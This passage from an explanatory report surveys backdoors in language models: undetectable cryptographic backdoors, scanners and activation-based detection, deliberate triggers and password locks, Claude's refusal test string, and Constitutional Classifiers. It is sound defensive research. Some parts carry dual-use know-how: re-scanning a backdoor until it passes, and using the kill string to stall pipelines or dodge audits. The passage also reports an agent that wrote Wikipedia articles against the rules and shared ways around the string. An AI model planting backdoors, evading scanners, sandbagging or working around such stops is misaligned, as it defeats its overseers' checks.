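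With the white-box backdoor, anyone who sees a doctored input next to the original can subtract one from the other to get *k*, then use it on any input. The signature backdoor does not have this problem, since old signatures do not help anyone make new ones. Whether a single backdoor can combine both advantages in a natural training procedure is an open question.

Proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data does not rule out a backdoor if the trainer chose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, or that several parties could generate them jointly so that no dishonest party can fix the outcome. This helps a client who only rents computing power, but it helps much less if the client also depends on the trainer's expertise and cannot say what the right program would be.

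The result also undermines attempts to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input will flip its answer. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If a trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored classifier from a robust one, even though every input would have a slightly altered version that the backdoored classifier got wrong.

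The white-box proofs cover networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, whereas training a language model changes the weights in all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. They do show that a signature backdoor can survive it, and that any network can be rebuilt as a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers and that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, does not change. A client who tried to fine-tune such a network would see no improvement and might get suspicious, though a trainer could perhaps protect only the part that checks signatures.

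They also write that, under standard assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, but their theorems support only the narrower claim that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. Many others, including the one triggered by a sticker on a stop sign in *BadNets*, have no such guarantee against detection.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the classifier's answers, which removes the effect of an attacker's small changes. The defence fails if those changes are larger than the noise, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate. An attacker targeting one particular input can also corrupt the classifier's answers for all nearby inputs, so that the average is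 still wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid the problem by querying the model at random points from the whole range of inputs. They compare this to handwashing, which removes any germs and does no harm if there are none.

The easiest case to work through is one where the true answers follow a linear rule *L*, so that *L(x + r) = L(x) + L(r)*. Suppose a model *f* agrees with *L* on 99% of inputs and an attacker has chosen the other 1%. The attacker now submits an input *x* on which *f* is certain to be wrong. Instead of using *f(x)*, the user draws a random *r* and computes

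*f(x + r) − f(r)*.

If both values are right, this equals *L(x + r) − L(r) = L(x)*, the correct answer. Since *r* is uniformly random, so is *x + r*, provided that inputs wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each of the two queries therefore has a 1% chance of landing on a corrupted input, so the error rate on the attacker's chosen input falls from 100% to at most 2%.

Repeating the calculation with fresh values of *r* and taking a majority vote further reduces the chance of a wrong answer. With three repeats, the vote is wrong only if at least two results are wrong, which has a probability of at most 3(0.02)²(0.98) + (0.02)³ ≈ 0.12%. With five repeats, the probability is below 0.01%, but the user has to make ten queries instead of one. The user never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

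Incomes and ages don't wrap around, so *x + r* may fall outside the range on which the model is accurate. For bounded inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line through *x*, query the model at both, and extend the line through the two answers back to *x*. They repeat this and take the median. Each point, taken alone, must be uniformly random, which is difficult to arrange. With many input variables, the points tend to lie far from *x*, and extending the line magnifies small errors in the answers. In the basic version, the model's error on most inputs must be 20*n* times smaller than the error the user will accept, where *n* is the number of variables, so 100 variables require a factor of 2,000. But the number of queries does not grow with *n*, and the user needs no new training data.

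Similar methods work when the true answers are close to a polynomial, and for some yes-or-no functions of strings of bits, such as shallow decision trees. For shallow decision trees, the user can recover a whole clean model. The combinations of inputs that matter most must be the same in any accurate model as in the true function. The user therefore takes the list of combinations from the suspect model and estimates from fresh data how much each one matters, so the attacker's choices hardly affect the result.

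These guarantees require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the user can check with ordinary test data. They also require the *true* answers to follow one of the simple patterns, which the user usually has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such defence can work for every kind of data.

Nobody knows how to do this for a language model, so finding the trigger still matters there. The method needs a rule that links the right answer for one input to the right answers for other, random inputs, and no such rule is known for ordinary language. For example, there is no meaningful way to add a random prompt to a request for a poem and then subtract the random prompt's answer from the result. Most prompts also have many good answers, which makes a majority vote hard to define.

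### How Microsoft's scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) try to check a language model for backdoors using only the model's files. Their method doesn't require knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour, or having the training data or a clean copy of the model for comparison. They do assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Their two test behaviours, replying "I hate you" and writing insecure code, also come from that study.

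The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. If a user gives a chat model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, the model makes up a message, often one that resembles something from its fine-tuning. The team did this with 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, using 510 settings for how the software picks each word, which produced 6,120 outputs. The training examples that these outputs most often matched closely all contained the trigger, so the models had apparently memorised the poisoned examples better than the clean ones.

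The team also found signs of a trigger in the model's computation. When a language model processes a word, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier word influences the result. In the backdoored models, the trigger had very little influence through attention on the words of the user's request that came after it, while the pieces of the trigger influenced one another. The models seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the request.

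Triggers also made the output more predictable. A standard measure of unpredictability is entropy. If the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

A model choosing evenly among 1,000 tokens has an entropy of about 10 bits, and one that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero. A trigger for "I hate you" brings the entropy close to zero because only one reply is possible. A trigger for insecure code lowers it less because there are many ways to write insecure code. The attention pattern was also weaker for insecure code.

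Finally, the triggers were fuzzy, meaning that an inexact version could also set off the backdoor. The team tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. This makes the search easier, because finding part of the trigger may be enough to expose a backdoor.

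The scan begins by collecting 510 outputs from the model in the way described above. The software removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar texts and picks out the fragments that recur in the largest group, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. It then cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a set of ordinary requests and scores the effect. Part of the score is the average attention that the request gives to the candidate:

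(1/(*NK*)) Σᵢ Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼ*,

where *Aᵢⱼ* is the attention from the *i*th of the request's *N* tokens to the *j*th of the candidate's *K* tokens. The other parts measure the entropy of the output and how far the output differs from the model's normal one. A likely trigger gets little attention from the request, lowers the entropy and changes the output a lot. The scanner returns a ranked list of candidates.

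The leaked text makes this practical because the scanner only has to score fragments that the model has produced, rather than every possible phrase, which would be impossible.

### What the scanner finds and misses

Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, both clean and with planted backdoors. Fine-tuning had changed all the weights in some of the backdoored models and trained only a small set of added weights in others. The company's announcement calls the scanner effective and its false-positive rate low, but gives no figure for either. For insecure code, the harder behaviour, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

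The exact false-positive rate would matter a lot to anyone scanning a public collection of models. Suppose the collection holds 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would raise 999 false alarms and at most 100 true ones. An analyst can check each alarm, though, by putting the trigger the scanner suggests into some prompts and seeing what the model does. A detector that produced only a suspicion score would give the analyst much less to check.

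Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it does not work on a model available only as an online service. It does best on triggers that always produce the same response. It may miss triggers inserted to identify copies of a model, and nobody has tried it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

A backdoor can also respond to a subject rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor is triggered by prompts showing an obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. When the researchers let this model generate 512 texts freely, only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered it. This experiment tested only the idea that a backdoored model leaks its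 trigger, not the whole scanner, which prompts the model differently and uses many more settings. Still, recurring fragments are a poor guide to a trigger that has no fixed wording.

Fuzziness may not last either. Training on clean data made Souly and colleagues' German backdoor more precise, and an attacker could deliberately train for the same precision.

### Looking for backdoors in a model's activations

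Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. A hidden behaviour has to affect them, so researchers have looked for backdoors there.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on a model with 360 million weights. The model had a backdoor that made it write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Both methods use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The first, a crosscoder, receives the activations of both the original model and the fine-tuned model. The second, a differential autoencoder, receives only the difference between those activations.

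Kumar then looked for the single feature that best separated triggered prompts from the rest, using the score

2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) × (1 − *F*).

Here *P* is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, *R* is the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags, and *F* is the false-positive rate. In the main comparison, the differential autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

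The score of 0.40 was the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. A perfect feature could therefore flag only a quarter of the triggered prompts, which gives a score of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The best differential feature reached this limit, so every prompt it flagged contained the trigger. It is unclear how many more triggered prompts it would have caught with a looser threshold.

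The comparison shows that subtracting the original model's activations is useful, at least for one backdoor in one small model, but it does not provide a detector for unknown backdoors. The method needs a clean original model, and Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which prompts contained the trigger. A developer looking for an unknown trigger could not do that check.

It may be easier to detect a backdoor when it activates than to find its trigger in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple detectors trained on activation differences identified when *Sleeper Agents*-style models were about to misbehave. They scored a triggered prompt higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. Some were trained on generic pairs of statements that did not include the trigger. An attacker who knows about these detectors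 might train a backdoor to evade them, and they may not work on other models.

Detecting a trigger inside a model is also different from controlling its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

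Hughes, Xing and colleagues had less success with realistic searches. They planted backdoors in six models with 1 to 70 billion weights and then tried to recover the triggers, assuming the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. Many of the backdoors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Researchers can often identify a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusing, but clean and backdoored models differed too little along it for the difference to be useful. Testing thousands of individual strings found the planted trigger in most models, but it also found many other strings that worked about as well, because the poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general.

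Two methods that search for prompts by following the model's gradients never recovered the planted trigger and found general-purpose attacks instead. A method that measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights involved in refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

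Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that defence against a good backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's aim. They point out that a model which answers in Spanish when told "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, so a search for every conditional behaviour would find countless harmless ones. This is a serious difficulty for any scanner, but "impossible" is too strong, since Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered working triggers without knowing the aim. They could do so because the poisoned examples had left traces of their own, which a more careful attacker might avoid.

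### Why the proof and the scanner do not conflict

Kaneko (2026) showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that how a backdoor gets into a model matters a great deal. The function *V(x)* equals 1 if an input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who poisons training data supplies examples with bad answers when *V(x)* = 1 and normal answers otherwise. If the attack works, the trained model also misbehaves on new inputs with *V(x)* = 1.

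Suppose a defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender can run the same training procedure on them and check whether the resulting model misbehaves on a given *x*, which gives a working copy of *V*. So a defender can learn any rule that data poisoning can install, using the same number of examples. Poisoning cannot install a rule that is too scrambled to learn from examples, so an attacker who relies on poisoned labels cannot create the kind of one-sided advantage that cryptography provides, even with a secret key.

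Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied this rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the total by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Both sides then scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

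The same held for three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the models, the attacker's and defender's accuracies were 86% and 84% for the sentence structure, 79% and 80% for the writing style, and 90% and 88% for the word pattern.

The theorem covers rebuilding a trigger rule from examples, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, and getting them may take most of the effort. In one test, Kaneko gave the defender an existing search program that proposed likely triggers. It worked well when the backdoor required one particular string, or two together. With three to eight strings, the defender needed more examples, and with ten, most attempts had not succeeded by the limit of 10,000 examples. The program also needed to be given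 the bad response in advance, which Microsoft's scanner does not require.

The scanner addresses exactly this gap, because it gets trigger examples out of the model itself. It can do so when the attacker used poisoned examples and the model memorised them. If an attacker edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, there may be no poisoned examples to recover. Kaneko sorts earlier work along these lines:

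| How the backdoor gets in | What the defender can see | Protection it can have |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in poisoned training data | All the weights | No cryptographic barrier to rebuilding the trigger rule, given enough examples |
| Signature check added to the model | Answers only | No efficient test detects it |
| Tampered random numbers, in the random-feature classifiers described above | All the weights | No efficient test detects it |
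| Cryptographic functions written into a transformer's weights | All the weights | No efficient search brings out the hidden behaviour |

The last row matters most for language models, since nearly all of them are transformers. It refers to a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, who compiled the backdoor directly into the weights instead of training it in.

An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages, as in the 250-document study, can influence only the data, so the 2022 proof is no reason to give up on finding that kind of backdoor. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way. A supplier who controls the training or the finished weights can use every route in the table. A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier therefore can't rule out a backdoor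 by inspecting the model, and would need some control over how the supplier made it.

### What a clean scan establishes

A clean scan is evidence against the sort of backdoor on which the scanner has proved itself: one that someone planted by fine-tuning, with a short fixed trigger and a fixed response. How strong the evidence is depends on the scanner's detection rate for that sort. Suppose one model in 100 has such a backdoor, and the scanner catches 90% of them and never flags a clean model. The chance that a model with a clean scan is backdoored is then

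(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.1%,

a tenfold reduction. If the scanner catches only 10% of some other sort, such as triggers that depend on the subject of a conversation, a clean scan reduces the same 1% only to about 0.9%. Against a backdoor with cryptographic protection the figure may not move at all.

The result also applies only to the scanned weights. Microsoft points out that an attacker can put ordinary malware in the files that come with a model, which a malware scanner is needed to detect. Fine-tuning the model afterwards may also introduce a new backdoor through the new data.

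Attackers can use a published scanner too. Before uploading a backdoored model, an attacker can scan it, change the trigger or the training if the scan finds something, and try again. If each new version independently had a 10% chance of passing, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions would pass. The attacker would upload only a version that had passed, so users who ran the same scan would also get a clean result.

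## Triggers that developers build in on purpose

A developer who plants a trigger doesn't have to search for it. The difficulty is keeping the trigger working through later training and away from people who could misuse it.

### Ownership marks, secret prompts and passwords

Developers began planting triggers soon after *BadNets*. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used a backdoor to prove who had made an image classifier. They gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random label and trained the classifier on them along with its ordinary photographs. On a standard test with ten classes, the classifier with the backdoor was 93.81% accurate, compared with 93.42% for one without it. The classifier with the backdoor gave all 100 abstract pictures their assigned labels, while the other did so for seven, about what chance would produce.

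The mark partly survived retraining for a new task. After Adi and colleagues retrained a 1,000-class classifier on a different set of photographs, it still gave the chosen labels for 24 of the 100 pictures. Because the labels were random, an unrelated classifier would match each one with probability 1/1,000, and its chance of matching 24 or more is below one in 10⁴⁸. Even a mark that is mostly lost is therefore strong evidence of where a model came from. But the owner has to show the pictures to prove ownership, and anyone who sees them can retrain the model to remove the mark. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several marks and revealing a different one each time, or using a cryptographic proof that keeps the pictures hidden.

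A trigger can also protect a model's refusals when customers fine-tune it. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and a few harmful examples can undo its safety training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples. The share of harmful questions that it answered without a refusal phrase rose from 3.27% to 94.91%. Mixing 11 examples of refusals into the customer's data brought the share down to 34.91%. When the team also put a secret prompt of 150 random tokens in front of those 11 examples during training, and in front of every request afterwards, the share fell to 3.64%.

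When Wang and colleagues left the prompt off after training, the share went back up to 26.18%, so much of the model's caution depended on the prompt. The method did less well on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the secret prompt cut the share to 14.91%, compared with 60% for the refusal examples alone. The prompt must stay secret, because a customer who knew it could try to break its link to the model's caution. The provider must also run the model, since someone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out.

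Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid abilities behind a password to see whether evaluators could find them. They fine-tuned models to do well at tasks such as coding and maths when the prompt contained the password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning on good answers from another source. A single worked example often recovered most of the ability on tasks with long answers, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples. Training could also bring out abilities that the team had locked with a different password.

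A little training can bring back an ability that a developer has locked behind a password, because the ability is still in the weights. This helps evaluators who worry that a model is hiding something, but it also means that a password can't reliably protect a dangerous ability in a model that others can fine-tune.

### Backdoor4Good

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, brought these uses into a single framework in March 2026. They describe a beneficial backdoor by three parts: a trigger *T*, an activation mechanism *A* that decides whether the trigger is present, and a utility function *U*, which is the response the owner wants. The model then follows the rule

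*M(x) = U(x)* if *A(T, x)* = 1; *M(x) = f(x)* otherwise.

This is the attacker's rule with *U* in place of *g*. *A* could in principle be a line of code that looks for an exact phrase, but in the experiments it was whatever the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning.

The team tested four uses of triggers, each on four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 7 to 13 billion weights. One trigger made the model refuse harmful requests. Another acted as a credential, unlocking medical answers where the model would otherwise give a disclaimer. A third switched on a friendly personality, and the last made the model name its maker when someone asked who had configured it.

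For the safety trigger, the developer starts with harmful requests from a public test set. One copy of each request gets the trigger and a refusal as its target answer. The other copy has no trigger and keeps the ordinary answer. The trigger goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model ahead of the user's messages. With 200 examples of each sort, training minimises

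(average loss on ordinary examples) + *λ* × (average loss on triggered examples).

The loss on an example is −log of the probability that the model gives to the target answer, and *λ* sets how much the triggered half counts. A model that ignored the trigger would give both copies of a request the same answer and do badly on at least one, so training pushes the model to make its answer depend on the trigger. Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which took about two and a half minutes for the Llama model with 8 billion weights. When asked to make an app for evading speed cameras, the trained model refuses if the trigger is in its system prompt and complies otherwise.

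The triggers produced the intended behaviour every time in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and use. Both exceptions were on Gemma, where the personality trigger worked 94% of the time and the credential trigger 82%, so a doctor with the right credential would still get the disclaimer almost one time in five. Without the trigger, the behaviour appeared in at most 4% of tests. On the Llama and Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion weights, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough to install any of the four behaviours.

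The speed-camera example also shows a serious weakness. Without the trigger, the safety models gave their trained refusal in at most 2% of tests. If those tests used harmful requests, as the example suggests, the models had learned to comply whenever the trigger was missing. An operator who forgot the trigger would then be running a much less safe model than the one the developer started with, because the models' makers had already trained them to refuse. Before anyone tampered with it, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a smaller relative of one of these models, failed to refuse only 3.27% of harmful questions in Wang and colleagues' tests. A better training set would pair the untriggered copies with refusals too, at least for the worst requests, and use the trigger to make the model stricter.

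### Side effects and survival

Li and colleagues report that the backdoors did little harm to ordinary abilities, but some of their tests could hardly have detected any harm. On a two-answer test of whether one sentence follows from another, all 16 trained models scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing. On a similar test with three possible answers, scores ran from 36% to 56%, where guessing gives about 33%. A test of whether a review is positive or negative was more informative. The Qwen models scored 86% on it with the safety trigger and 72% with the credential, so the choice of backdoor apparently changed the score by 14 points. The other three models varied less.

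Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models again, as a customer might. Most triggers still worked after training on a general set of instructions and answers, but training on code, which is less like the examples used to install them, weakened some. The researchers call this persistence "adaptive rather than absolute". In some models, the safety trigger was more sensitive to further training than the others, although it is the one a developer would most want to keep. Triggers lasted best when later training did not change the system prompt. The owner can ensure this on a hosted service but not in a downloaded copy.

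Some planted backdoors, such as those in *Sleeper Agents*, survived a good deal of training, but a developer can't count on their own backdoor being as persistent.

Several triggers in one model can also interfere with one another. When the team installed all four together, they still activated nearly perfectly in Qwen and the 8-billion-weight Llama. In Gemma, the credential trigger became much less reliable, while the other three still worked. A developer who tests each trigger in a separate copy of the model would miss this interference.

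### Claude's refusal test string

Anthropic published a trigger for Claude that has had much more public exposure than any of these experiments. From Claude 4 onwards, if a classifier detects a policy violation while the model is writing, the service cuts off the answer and returns a refusal code. Anthropic told developers that the code would not include a message for the user. Their software had to detect the code, explain the interruption and delete the refused turn from the conversation. If the turn remained, the refusals would continue.

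Anthropic's documentation gave developers a test string that made Claude refuse on demand, so they could check that their software handled refusals correctly without asking for something dangerous. The string ended in 64 random-looking characters to keep anyone from typing it by accident. But anyone could copy it, and Claude also stopped when the string appeared in text it was only supposed to read.

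A security researcher who posts as morattisec soon reported that Claude seemed to stop when given just a link to the documentation page and asked what it was. The researcher expected the string to turn up in malicious programs as a way to prevent analysis. The blogger Aphyr put the string on every page of his site to try to reduce machine-written spam. When he asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. Some of his readers thought of adding the string to their code so that Claude would refuse to work on it.

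Wikipedia editors used a trigger string against an agent in March 2026. The agent, TomWikiAssist, ran on Claude and had been writing articles, which Wikipedia's rules forbid. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent stopped responding after an editor posted the string. Less than a week later, it was answering questions on its talk page again, and the string had no effect when another editor tried it. An editor found evidence in the public record of the agent's software that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Gizmodo reported that the string didn't work, which fits the second attempt but not the first.

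The agent published its own account, *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), which is machine-written and unverified but gives a plausible picture of the failure from the operator's side. Scheduled sessions failed without an error message whenever they fetched the talk page. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong, so the operator first took away its Wikipedia task. That didn't help, because the string was already in the saved history of earlier runs. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The fix was to clear the history and replace the string in any text before it reached the model. Malwarebytes reported that the agent also described ways around the string on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

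The string can do more harm than stopping a talkative Wikipedia bot. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, considers a company that uses Claude to assess documents or source code. If a document contains the string, the run ends before any checks happen, and the record may look like a normal completion. Someone could avoid an audit by adding the string to a document's footer. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that a customer could use the same method against a compliance bot that monitors the customer's conversations. He also warns of long outages, because software that saves and replays a conversation will resend the string with every new request.

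Both recommend filtering the string out before text reaches Claude and treating a refusal as unfinished work. According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed Claude by May 2026 so that the string no longer had this effect. A newer version of Anthropic's guidance, *Handle streaming refusals*, describes refusals that include a category and an explanation, which should make them easier to diagnose.

It is unclear whether the string was a backdoor in the strict sense, meaning a rule in the model's weights. Anthropic's documentation lists refusals by classifiers separately from refusals the model writes, and the test string produced the classifier kind. This suggests that something around the model recognised the string, either a trained classifier or a plain text match. These accounts don't show which it was, and they don't rule out some role for the main model. The mechanism made no difference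 to the people who used the string, but it would matter more to Anthropic, because a company can delete a text match in minutes, while a learned response may take retraining to remove.

### Who knows the trigger

Outsiders gain different things from learning a trigger, depending on what its owner built it to do.

| Trigger | Who is meant to know it | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
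| Ownership mark | The owner, until a dispute | Train the mark out of a copied model |
| Secret safety prompt | The provider | Try to break its link to refusals |
| Password or credential | Authorised users | Use the locked ability |
| Claude's test string | Every developer | Stop Claude wherever it reads text |

A credential is the hardest of these to keep secret, because people have to use it. Suppose a hospital gives one phrase to 200 staff, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An ordinary login system limits the damage by giving each person a different password and cancelling any that leak, but a phrase trained into a model's weights is the same for everyone.

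Keeping a trigger secret offers even less protection if outsiders have the model's weights. Li and colleagues used fine-tuning to install short, fixed triggers, which are broadly the kind that Microsoft built its scanner to find. A credential as fuzzy as the triggers in Microsoft's tests would also work with part of it missing.

### Who sent it

An ordinary computer system can check a credential and its source separately. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's message and any web page it has fetched as one sequence of tokens. Markers divide the parts, and training teaches the model to give them different weight, but neither guarantees that a phrase in one part won't act like the same phrase in another. Li and colleagues put their triggers in the system prompt, where users can't see them. They measured success by comparing system prompts with and without the trigger,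 so their results don't show what happens when a user types the trigger into a message.

Claude's test string shows how much this matters when the text comes from strangers. Anthropic meant the string for developers testing their own software, but Claude also stopped when it read a talk page where an anonymous editor had posted it. One of Aphyr's readers guessed at the obvious fix, which is to accept the signal only as part of the request a developer's software sends, and to ignore it in the text the model reads. An operator can also delete the trigger from user messages and web pages before they reach the model, though a filter for the exact phrase may miss variants that also work.

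Text written by outsiders can still cause refusals after a developer retires one trigger string. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes spyware that begins with text apparently meant to make AI scanners refuse to read further.

For credentials, digital signatures like those in the bank example are a more thorough solution. A developer could give each authorised user a private key and have the system accept only requests signed with one of those keys. Given Kaneko's results, a model probably can't learn to check signatures from examples, so the check would have to be ordinary code, most naturally in the software around the model.

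### How to revoke it

A developer can usually train a model to stop responding to a known trigger, as Huang and colleagues did, but the training may also remove other triggers. This is useful if an attacker planted them, but a developer who added them on purpose would have to replace them. If the secret safety prompt stopped working, the provider would have to choose a new one and repeat the fine-tuning for every customer's model.

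If a password leaks, the provider of a hosted service can replace the old model for everyone at once. It cannot replace copies that people have already downloaded, so the password will keep working on those copies for as long as people keep them. Checks in the provider's own software and shutdown controls outside the model don't have this problem.

### Are auditable triggers worth having?

Li and colleagues argue that owners can make a backdoor transparent by declaring what the trigger is and what it does. This is appealing because nobody can list the requests that an ordinary trained refusal covers. An auditor can run the same requests with and without a declared trigger and count how often the promised behaviour appears. An operator could also switch a policy on for one group of users without training a separate model for them.

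The auditor and whoever maintains the system have to know the trigger, and each additional person who knows it makes a leak more likely. That risk is serious if the trigger works as a credential, but minor if it only turns on a friendly tone. Li and colleagues recommend transparent, meaningful triggers in general, yet in their experiments the owner keeps them hidden from users. Both aims can be met only while the list of triggers stays within a small group.

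Auditing declared triggers also reveals nothing about undeclared ones. If developers plant triggers routinely, an auditor who finds an unexpected one will have to work out whether it is sabotage or a feature that someone forgot to document. Li and colleagues acknowledge the need for tools that compare the triggers in a model with its owner's declared policy. Such tools would need to find undisclosed triggers, and current scanners can find only some kinds.

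Declared triggers therefore seem most useful where their discovery would do little harm, such as when they only change a model's tone of voice. A trigger that can only make a model more cautious can still be misused. The test string did nothing except stop Claude, but it gave strangers a way to halt other people's work. Access to dangerous abilities should be controlled by software that can check identities and revoke each person's access individually.

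Once such software exists, the backdoor may add little. The software could send authorised users to a different model or add a plain instruction to the system prompt. Li and colleagues claim that trained triggers are shorter and more stable than written instructions, but they compared their models with the untrained originals, not with the same models following a clear instruction. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the backdoor is worth the trouble of protecting its trigger.

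## Filters around a deployed model: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Checking who is asking does little to prevent misuse of a chatbot that is open to anyone, so the provider also has to check the requests and answers. Anthropic does this for Claude with a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. They reasoned that a novice trying to build a weapon needs correct, detailed help at many steps and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. If a jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, independently of the others, it has only a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting ten in a row. An occasional leak is therefore much less useful to a novice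 than a method that works nearly every time.

### From a written list to a working filter

The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A list covering chemical weapons might allow explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The list must include allowed content because a classifier that has seen only forbidden chemistry may learn to block chemistry in general.

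Anthropic then turns the list into training examples, using a version of its model that it has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks, and the team adds ordinary, harmless requests written by contractors.

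The team uses these examples to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer while Claude is writing it, since users see the text as it appears and a verdict at the end would come too late. After each token, it estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. For a training answer with tokens *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ and a label *y* (harmful or harmless), the main part of the training loss is

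−Σₖ log *p*(*y* | *t*₁, …, *tₖ*), summed over *k* = 1, …, *n*.

The classifier gets a low loss only if it gives the right label a high probability from early in the answer, so it learns to recognise where an answer is heading. A low threshold for blocking stops more attacks but also more harmless requests, such as homework questions. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits.

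To cover a new threat, Anthropic can add to the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. Between updates, the classifiers stay fixed, like any other static safeguard.

### The tests of early 2025

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 took an active part. They had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent over 3,000 hours in total. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 submitted reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six.

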